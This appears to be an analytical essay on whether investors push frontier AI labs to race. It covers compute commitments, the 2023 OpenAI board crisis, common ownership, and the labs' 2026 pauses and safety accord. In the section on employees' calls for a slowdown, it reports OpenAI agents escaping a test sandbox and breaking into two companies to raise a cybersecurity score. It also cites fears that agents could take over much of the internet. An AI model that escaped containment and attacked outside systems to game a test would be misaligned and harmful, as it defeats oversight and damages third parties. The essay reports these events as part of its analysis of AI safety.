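Some rivals were spending more than Anthropic, so he had an interest in defending its choices. Anthropic's prospectus later that year listed $895.4 billion of commitments, but these cover many years, and its revenue was by then running at about $68 billion a year, nearly seven times the level in January. Anthropic seems to have made bigger commitments as its forecasts became safer, which is what we would expect if his argument were right.

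The danger of bankruptcy also explains how investors' money can speed up a lab that never spends it. Suppose a lab must order next year's compute now and thinks its revenue that year is equally likely to be $50 billion or $100 billion. Ignoring its other costs, it can safely order only $50 billion's worth if it has no savings. With $30 billion from investors in the bank, it can order $80 billion's worth and still pay for it if revenue is low. If revenue is high, revenue covers the whole order and the $30 billion stays in the bank. The lab would then appear from its accounts to live on its revenue, although it could safely order the extra compute only because of its investors.

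### Would someone else have invested?

Some investors argue that refusing to invest in a lab changes nothing because the lab will raise the money anyway. This is close to true for a famous lab that many people want to invest in. Suppose a lab wants to raise $10 billion at a valuation of $200 billion, and an investor who would have provided $1 billion refuses. If others will buy those shares when the price is 2 percent lower, the lab sells 5.1 percent of itself instead of 5 percent and buys the same amount of compute. DeepSeek found investors who accepted shares without voting rights and a five-year ban on selling them, which suggests that many investors were interested.

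Late-stage companies also have many kinds of possible replacement investors. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, cite an estimate that mutual funds, hedge funds and other non-traditional investors supplied over three quarters of late-stage venture funding between 2014 and 2016.

The argument is much weaker for a lab's first rounds. Few people believe in the company then, and its first large investor gives other investors a reason to take it seriously. Lerner and Nanda worry that a small number of venture investors decide where much of the money for radical new technology goes. If a few of them refuse, a founder may have nobody else to ask.

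Investors who provide more than cash are also harder to replace. In the chip deal for Anthropic described in section 1, lenders accepted a much lower interest rate if Broadcom had promised to cover their losses. At the higher rate, interest on the protected $30 billion would have cost up to about $825 million more a year, and some lenders might have refused to lend at all. Investors' attention can also matter. Lerner and Nanda describe a study of new airline routes that made it easier for venture investors to visit companies they already owned shares in. Those companies then performed better, which shouldn't have happened if their investors had supplied only cash.

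Investors as a group can't be replaced, even where any one of them can. Before 1979, pension funds stayed out of venture capital and other investors didn't make up the difference. If they had, the change in the rules that year would have had little effect. If a lab replaces an investor with money that would have gone to another AI lab, it still gets its full round, but the industry as a whole has less capital.

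Tallinn used the same reasoning in reverse when he tried to displace money from investors who cared less about safety. That could work if a lab needed only a fixed sum. But he led Anthropic's first major round, when the company was new and investors were hardest to replace, so his money may have helped it attract other investors instead of crowding them out. A lab that can always use more compute has little reason to turn investors away, and Anthropic went on to raise more than a thousand times as much.

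## Do investors push labs to go faster?

Nobody has documented a frontier lab that decided to slow down and then reversed that decision because its investors objected. Such a case would be the clearest proof that investors push labs to go faster. But investors did once help reverse a board's decision to fire a lab's chief executive.

### The five days when OpenAI had fired Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board fired Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, a board member, had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating a bad environment for developing safe AGI, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Lopatto (2026), who covered the same trial, reported that the directors didn't consult Microsoft or any other investor.

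The investors had little formal power to object. Some venture firms considered suing, but Fortune (2023) reported that they had few options. However, they had money that OpenAI's staff wanted. Thrive Capital, the largest investor after Microsoft, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. It hadn't yet sent the money, and it told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its actions, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV. Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global also wanted him back.

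The sale gave employees a reason to side with the investors. In April, investors had bought shares at a valuation of $29 billion. An employee's shares worth $1 million at that price would now sell for about $3 million, but perhaps only if Altman returned.

The directors at first resisted the pressure. They offered Altman's job to several executives and appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and it was willing to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. By Monday most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and Sutskever had apologised for his part in the firing. The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. The share sale then went ahead as planned,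 Nover reported in *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*.

### Did investors or employees bring him back?

Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Helen Toner, another director who had voted to fire Altman, gave Microsoft more of the credit, saying its offer "changed the calculus" by making the employees' threats much more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding Altman's return. He said he had made the offer because employees were already planning to leave, and he didn't want them to start a separate company or join other firms.

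These accounts are compatible. The employees made the threat, and Microsoft's offer made it easy to carry out. Nobody would have accepted the offer if the staff had been content with Shear. Without the offer, hundreds of people would have had to find other jobs or raise money for a new lab. Many would probably have succeeded, but the board would have had more time to persuade some of them to stay.

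Nadella also rejected some candidates for OpenAI's new board and approved others. He proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Microsoft had a lot to lose because it had diverted scarce computers from its own AI teams to OpenAI, and Nadella described the partnership as "a massive dependency", according to GeekWire.

So investors, with the staff on their side, can influence who runs a lab. Their effect on speed is harder to judge. Shear had written two months earlier that he wanted AI development slowed from a speed of 10 to 1 or 2, but when he took the job he said the board hadn't fired Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive, which would have left one fewer lab in the race. Altman's return ended the possibility of a slowdown under Shear or a merger.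 But if the board had held out, much of the staff would have continued similar work at Microsoft, and the field might have moved just as fast.

### Money with conditions attached

Investors can also make future funding depend on growth. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in March 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. Google can delay some of this money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones.

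A lab that paused might miss these targets. But Anthropic has usually exceeded the revenue targets. It had used none of Google's extra money by the end of June and had over $130 billion in cash. The conditions give Anthropic a reason to grow, but they probably haven't changed any of its decisions yet.

OpenAI's 2023 investment terms also made delay expensive. They capped Microsoft's return on its $13 billion at $92 billion, and the cap was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. A one-year delay would have let Microsoft take about $18 billion more, out of profits that would otherwise have gone to the non-profit. This mattered only if OpenAI earned enough to pay all its investors their maximum returns, about $275 billion in total. A restructuring in 2025 replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares.

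### Bills that only growth can pay

A lab can also put itself under pressure by promising to buy compute. In the 11 months to August 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend $517 billion on 14.8 gigawatts of capacity, according to reporting by The Information cited in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026).

Anthropic's October prospectus gave many of the individual amounts but left the totals blank, so readers added them up differently. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz counted $637 billion, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026), while Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amendment of 10 November raised the company's own total from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, for purchases and leases until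 2045.

Some of these promises are much firmer than others. The table uses the October figures that Zinner collected.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | About $114.5 billion minimum | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion minimum | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
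| Microsoft | $44.9 billion minimum | To May 2033 | Only for a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google's chips, from several providers | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | The amount depends on delivery and use |

Customers have promised Anthropic far less. At the end of June 2026, it had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little notice. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

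Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion. It expects to owe about $381 billion more by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by about 70 percent to cover these payments, before paying any staff. If revenue stayed at $68 billion, Anthropic's cash would cover the difference for about two and a half years after September 2027.

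Revenue had grown by much more than that in the first nine months of 2026. Amodei has also said he plans for growth near the 10th percentile of Anthropic's forecasts, so that the company can still pay if demand disappoints. The pressure is therefore weak while business is good, but it becomes strong if growth stalls. However, the forecasts probably assume that Anthropic keeps releasing better models, so a deliberate pause could push revenue below even his cautious plan.

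The commitments mainly hurt a lab if it falls behind its rivals. If Anthropic paused alone, customers could switch to a better model from OpenAI or Google. If all the labs paused together, customers would have no better model to switch to, and revenue could keep growing as more companies adopted the existing models.

A lab also saves less by pausing once it has promised to pay for its chips. Before it signs a contract, it can avoid the cost of renting chips by cancelling a research programme. After it signs, it owes the minimum payment either way, so it will probably use the chips for something. It could use them to serve customers or do safety research, but if it already has enough capacity for those, more capability research costs it almost nothing extra.

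OpenAI has made larger commitments relative to its revenue. In November 2025 Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, more than 100 times the company's revenue that year. By February 2026 it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the lower one suggests that OpenAI could still revise some of its plans. Altman has since postponed its stock market listing until at least 2027, so it hasn't had to publish the kind of detail that Anthropic did.

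The managers signed these contracts by choice, not because investors overruled them. But investors' money made suppliers more willing to sign, which helped the founders make promises that now limit their freedom to slow down.

### Can shareholders overrule the founders?

Stuart Russell argued in section 1 that investors would oust a chief executive who tried to disarm. Anthropic's investors can't do that, because its seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes. Those votes come from a single special share, held through a company, that Anthropic can't dilute by issuing more shares. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google hold shares that normally have no votes.

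The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that investors elected only one of seven directors even before the listing. Outside shareholders could gain influence if most of the co-founders disagreed, because the founders' special share would then vote in the same proportions as the public. The founders lose the share if their number in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days.

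Investors in earlier technology companies often had more say than investors in AI labs do. When Facebook and Uber went public, each had a venture firm that owned about 11 percent of the company and had a partner on its board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). Anthropic raised its money from roughly 300 investors and OpenAI from roughly 230. Microsoft is an exception, with 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company.

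Shareholders who can't vote out the founders can still sell. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a lab to raise money and reduces the value of its employees' shares. At OpenAI in 2023, the board had the legal power to fire Altman but couldn't keep the staff. One reader of *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* added that future investors watch how a lab treats its current ones.

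Anthropic's founders are in a stronger position than OpenAI's board was, because they have far more cash and the staff have no rival leader to follow. If they keep going fast, it isn't because of shareholders' votes. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up Anthropic's own AI research, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow its development unless the other labs do too. This evidence suggests that the founders chose this speed, though they did so while facing competitors and large bills.

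Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety so that it would look like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic described itself differently in order to attract shareholders, even though those shareholders would have almost no votes.

### Investors who own several labs

An investor with shares in several labs might prefer them to race less. In the example from section 2, a one-month head start was worth $5 billion to one lab and cost its two rivals a combined $5 billion. Someone who owned an equal fraction of all three would gain nothing from the head start but would lose from a catastrophe at any of them.

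Gan's formula can include this idea. Suppose each lab's managers value a dollar for a rival at w times a dollar for their own lab. The hurdle for accepting a month of delay becomes:

[Nr + (1 − w)κ(N − 1)π] / [1 + w(N − 1)]

With w at 0, the hurdle is the original 8.3 percent. With w at 0.2, it falls to 4.8 percent, because managers gain less from taking the prize and care more about the harm they do to rivals. Gan's results for similar hurdles imply a takeoff of about 28 months instead of 18. With w at 1, the hurdle is 0.25 percent, the same as under a rule that binds every lab. Even a little concern for rivals' shareholders could therefore slow the race a lot, if managers acted on it.

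Economists call this overlap common ownership. Ederer and Tecu explain that it might reduce competition without any agreement between the companies. Investors could talk to managers, vote their shares, set executives' pay so that it depends less on beating competitors, or put the same people on several boards. The usual worry is that customers then pay higher prices and companies innovate less.

The best-known evidence comes from airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) compared American routes over time and found that fares rose when the airlines on a route came to have more shareholders in common. It estimated that fares were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been with separate owners. Airlines' ownership might change for reasons connected with fares, so the paper also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large fund manager, which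 changed how much the airlines' owners overlapped and was very unlikely to have been caused by fares on a particular route.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) studied the same industry and reached the opposite conclusion in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The original measure combines data on who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route. They found that the link with fares came from the passenger shares, not from ownership, which is a serious problem because fares and passenger shares affect each other. The original result also depended on assumptions about who controlled an airline during bankruptcy. Even economists who accept that result disagree about how a fund with a few percent of an airline's stock could influence ticket prices.

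AI labs share many investors. The Philadelphia Inquirer counted at least 95 that had put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic. WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren't Picking Sides* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of OpenAI's investors also backed Anthropic, and NDTV reported that many of the shared investors had backed xAI too. These figures count investors, so they don't show how much of each lab the shared investors own.

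No published study appears to have tested whether this overlap softens competition between AI labs, but there are reasons to expect little effect. Venture firms used to avoid backing direct competitors because they considered it a conflict of interest, and Sound Ventures asked both Altman and Amodei for permission before it invested in Anthropic as well as OpenAI. An investor who needs the founders' permission to buy shares is in a poor position to ask them to slow down. Anthropic's founders hold the most votes there, and their wealth depends mainly on their own lab.

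Investing in several labs can also intensify the race. An investor who fears missing the winner may fund two labs instead of one, so both have more money to spend on compute. The largest shared investors also sell compute to the labs. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it might gain if the two labs spent less on trying to overtake each other, but its cloud business would lose sales.

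## Did the labs slow down when money or opinion turned against speed?

If investors' money makes labs race, the labs should slow down when investors lose confidence. AI share prices fell sharply in January 2025, and again in September 2026 after the heads of leading labs called for slower development. We can treat such events as rough natural experiments, but several things changed together each time, and the labs may have been responding to any of them.

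### The shock of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model it had trained cheaply, and investors began to doubt that AI would need as many chips as they had expected. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

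The biggest buyers of AI chips didn't cut their spending plans. Within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases, and Meta kept the plan it had published three days before it. All three ended up spending more than they had planned. The table gives their total capital expenditure in billions of dollars.

| Company | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025 after the shock | Spent in 2025 |
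|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 75 | 91 |
| Amazon | 83 | About 100 | 131 |
| Meta | 39 | 60 to 65 | 72 |

The shock hardly affected these companies' own funds, though. They paid for most of this spending from profits, and Meta's shares rose on the day Nvidia's fell, since cheaper AI benefits a company that buys chips. This shows that rich companies didn't share the market's doubts, but not what they would have done had they run short of money.

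OpenAI did depend on investors, and it tried to speed up. On the day of the fall, Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model that was already nearly ready. At the end of March it announced a $40 billion funding round, led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. That was almost twice its valuation the previous October, so private investors hadn't turned against OpenAI. DeepSeek had also become a closer rival, and in Gan's model a closer rival gives every other lab more reason to hurry.

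Microsoft came closest to cutting its orders. In February and March 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had cancelled some leases and dropped plans for data centres that would have used about 2 gigawatts. They thought Microsoft had reserved more than it needed, partly because it had decided not to support some of OpenAI's additional training. Microsoft still planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, and the analysts said its competitors Google and Meta took over some of the space it gave up.

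### What 1,200 employees asked for

In 2026 the pressure to slow down came first from the models' behavior. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. They had broken into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic had already called in June for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

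A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the whole frontier, but they didn't ask any lab to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

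The signatories said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Employees of Google and Meta signed too, and those companies fund their labs from profits, so the pressure can't come only from investors in startups. But the phrase is broad enough to include investors, since a lab that falls behind may lose them to a rival, along with customers and researchers. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the phrase also had a company's approval.

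### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI then slowed part of its work without waiting for its rivals. In early August it paused some internal work on a model called Astra and delayed the model's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Tests had suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores, for its newest models. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the largest run OpenAI had planned stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results as its reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

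OpenAI also moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It began to monitor more of its training. *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese-language article in Yicai, reports OpenAI's estimate that this would add about 20 percent to the compute used by the monitored work. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay to Astra's wider release lasted about three months at most.

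The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI's relations with its investors. Liu cites reports that some shareholders were disappointed because revenue had grown only 18 percent from the previous quarter, to $6.7 billion. OpenAI's operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was more than $11.5 billion. If investors had been dictating OpenAI's pace, we would expect them to resist any pause at that moment, but this one barely affected the products that customers were about to buy, so investors had little reason to object.

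A company with growing losses might also welcome a pause for other reasons. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists several cynical ones. The labs might want rules that keep newcomers out, need to cut spending before going public, or have run out of compute. Some of the commenters Liu quotes suspected that labs would start citing safety whenever a training run disappointed them.

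OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run fits nearly all of these explanations, since that run would be the most expensive and probably the most dangerous. The timing favours safety as the reason, because OpenAI stopped within weeks of a serious break-in and an alarming test result. A shortage of money had been building for much longer, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI acted in August.

Siegler also describes a quieter retreat at Microsoft and Amazon, two much richer companies. Their chief executives had both said they were comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier, and their businesses were moving toward offering customers a choice of models at a reasonable price. Both companies own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can profit from the leaders without overtaking them. Amazon says it still intends to build a frontier model, and neither company was at the frontier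 to begin with. Even so, companies with plenty of capital don't always spend it trying to be first.

### Amodei's essay and the fall in AI shares

Public alarm grew in September. Randall reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay that began the industry's most explicit argument yet for slowing down.

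In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have been of little use because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. The models were now worth studying, he wrote, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

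Amodei's plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow a lab down. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The limits on speed are in the second step, which depends on his rivals and the government.

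Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk publicly backed the proposal. AI-related shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September. According to Randall, investors worried that an industry-wide slowdown would hurt many companies and discourage customers from adopting AI.

This contrasts with Gan's model, in which a rule that slows every lab raises the labs' combined value by making them less likely to suffer a catastrophe. One explanation is that chipmakers and other suppliers, whose shares make up much of the AI market, would sell less during a slowdown and aren't part of the bargain between the labs. Investors may also think a catastrophe is much less likely than Amodei does, or not consider it when they price shares. In either case, the fall suggests that shareholders would lose money in the short run from a slowdown that the labs' leaders said they wanted.

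Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would necessarily mind the calls for a slowdown. He told CNBC that a genuine slowdown would mean cancelling the share listings, using no more compute and training no more models. Two days earlier Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026, but neither company had offered to take the other two steps, and Anthropic's compute commitments kept growing that autumn.

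Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the labs' promises to slow down also worried some startups that use their models. A business that builds its product on a lab's models may expect them to keep improving and can look for another supplier if they don't. The risk of losing customers could therefore discourage a lab from slowing down alone, much as investors could.

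### Why OpenAI stayed private

Altman's decision not to list OpenAI's shares in 2026 is the clearest case of a lab passing up a chance to raise money while citing safety. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said he was happy to do the safety work as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

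OpenAI had other reasons to wait, some of them older. In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, The New York Times reported that the company was leaning toward a listing in 2027. One of its main considerations was the listing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped and then quickly fallen. War in Iran was unsettling the markets. If OpenAI had listed in the autumn, it would also have been compared with Anthropic, which was growing much faster. Safety may have decided the matter for Altman, but it can't have been the original reason for the delay.

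OpenAI could wait only because it had other sources of capital. It needs outside money to cover an operating loss of $12.3 billion a quarter, or about $49 billion a year. On 22 September SoftBank was selling high-risk bonds to pay for its investment in OpenAI, and Bloomberg reported early interest of more than $20 billion. The private money let OpenAI avoid taking on a new group of shareholders at a difficult time and keep spending at the same rate.

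In the Fortune interview, Altman defended OpenAI's complicated structure of a non-profit overseeing the company. He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", which comes close to admitting that shareholders can make it harder to slow down. He also said OpenAI felt no pressure to go public, but that doesn't imply that a public company would be free of shareholder pressure.

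Smaller AI-related companies had less choice. SoftBank's energy business and the nuclear company Holtec postponed their listings in September after investors balked (Goswami, 2026, *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*). Goswami saw weakness among smaller deals while the main AI investments were holding up. So investors were withdrawing from companies that might supply electricity to data centres while still lending to pay for a stake in a frontier lab. A lasting shortage of money for power plants could limit the labs' compute in a few years, but it wouldn't have slowed their research that autumn.

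### An accord without a speed limit

In the same interview, Altman suggested that the leading AI companies might soon announce a pact to slow development. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

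Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Gan applied his model to the accord and found that it wouldn't slow the race. The accord doesn't change how much ground a lab loses to its rivals by waiting, so every lab still puts half its compute into capability research.

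The audits might lead labs to do more safety work, and Gan tested that too. If every lab raises its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. But the labs also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no compute for customers. More safety work makes each month of waiting less valuable, so they wait less. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

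Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it produced 25 percent more knowledge and the labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But the labs would speed up, which would bring the chance back up to 66 percent and undo about a quarter of the benefit.

The accord could still help in a way that Gan's model leaves out. The auditors could expose a lab that secretly sped up, as Fudenberg and Koh hoped evaluators would, if they examined training as well as finished models and if rivals learned what they found. But the accord doesn't require the companies to publish audit results.

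The companies may also have had legal reasons not to agree to a speed limit. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A law firm that Gan cites says even the accord's promise of regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to develop products more slowly would be harder to defend.

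### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to improve later ones.

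He called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Under Gan's formula, a six-week delay in a race among three evenly matched labs lowers the delayed lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.1 percent. In the invented example from section 2, where the prize is $300 billion and each lab is worth $200 billion, this costs the lab about $7 billion, or 3.4 percent of its value. Few shareholders would welcome the loss, but the lab could easily survive it.

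Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes, so other shareholders couldn't have blocked the delay. They could still sell their shares, but the price didn't collapse. The shares had fallen below the offer price in their first week, and by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it, according to Fortune. Other news was moving the shares that week, so this doesn't mean that investors liked the delay. Amodei announced the delay after the listing, so we also can't tell whether an earlier announcement would have lowered the offer price.

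The delay is good evidence that a lab can slow one part of its work without its rivals' agreement. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the delay slowed the company overall, because researchers could use the same chips for other experiments. Anthropic was also ahead of OpenAI in revenue, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can be somewhat more cautious and still win.

The labs' main delays in 2026 had these causes:

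| When | Lab | What it held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July | Anthropic | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks | US export controls |
| June and July | OpenAI | Full release of GPT-5.6 | Officials' concern about its abilities |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its newest models, for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results |
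| From August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same |
| Announced in November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |

Nolan reported the two delays in June and July, which followed the government's intervention. None of the companies blamed a shortage of money, but we would expect that whether or not money matters, because investors kept funding the leading labs throughout the year. These events are therefore much better evidence of how labs respond to danger than of how they would respond to losing their capital.

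### Do the labs blame the right people?

The labs' leaders mostly cite their rivals when they explain why they can't slow down further. Amodei's September essay mentions a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", but he proposes an agreement between companies and then between countries. He doesn't propose any change to how investors fund AI.

A company about to sell shares has good reasons to blame rivals rather than investors. It would be strange to invite the public to invest while complaining that investors push AI companies into danger. Blaming rivals also supports the case for a rule that binds everyone, which would protect the leading companies' positions. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He probably meant to make the idea acceptable to rivals, but it would also reassure shareholders.

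The explanation could still be true, because people with different financial interests gave much the same account of the pressure on them. OpenAI had ruled out a listing for the year, so Altman had less need to flatter stock-market investors, and he wanted other companies and governments to join in. The Google and Meta employees weren't trying to sell shares in a new company, although many of them probably own shares in their employers.

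Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also puts some of the responsibility on the labs. He says Anthropic can influence other labs more if it leads them, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race to superintelligence, and that a lab could set a good example from second place.

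Anthropic's founders chose this strategy before they had many investors and kept control of it when they listed the company. Outside capital paid for the lead that Amodei now says speeds up everyone else. A smaller Anthropic might still have published its safety methods, but it would have given OpenAI and Google less reason to hurry.

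## Does deep funding make a lab more careful?

A smaller Anthropic would have put less pressure on its rivals, but it might also have taken more risks. One argument for funding labs generously is that a company close to failure takes bigger risks because its owners have little left to lose, while a rich company has the money to hold a product back until it is safe. If that is right, a collapse in funding could slow the remaining labs but also make them more dangerous.

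### Why a lab with little to lose might gamble

In a hypothetical example, two labs have each finished a new model. They differ only in that one is worth $100 billion and the other $1 billion. Releasing the model now, instead of after three months of safety tests, would earn either lab an extra $2 billion but carry a 5 percent chance of an accident that does $60 billion of damage. The tests would remove that danger.

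If the rich lab skips the tests, it has a 95 percent chance of gaining $2 billion and a 5 percent chance of paying $60 billion. On average it loses $1.1 billion, so it should wait. The poor lab faces the same odds, but its owners can't lose more than the $1 billion they have, so they gain $1.85 billion on average by skipping the tests. With these numbers, owners need about $38 billion at stake before waiting becomes the better choice.

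The poor lab may not be able to wait. If it spends $400 million a month, its $1 billion will run out before the tests end. Its owners would then choose a risky release over certain closure, even if an accident were more likely than not. A struggling lab with a willing buyer has less reason to gamble. Microsoft gave Inflection this kind of way out, and Amazon did the same for Adept.

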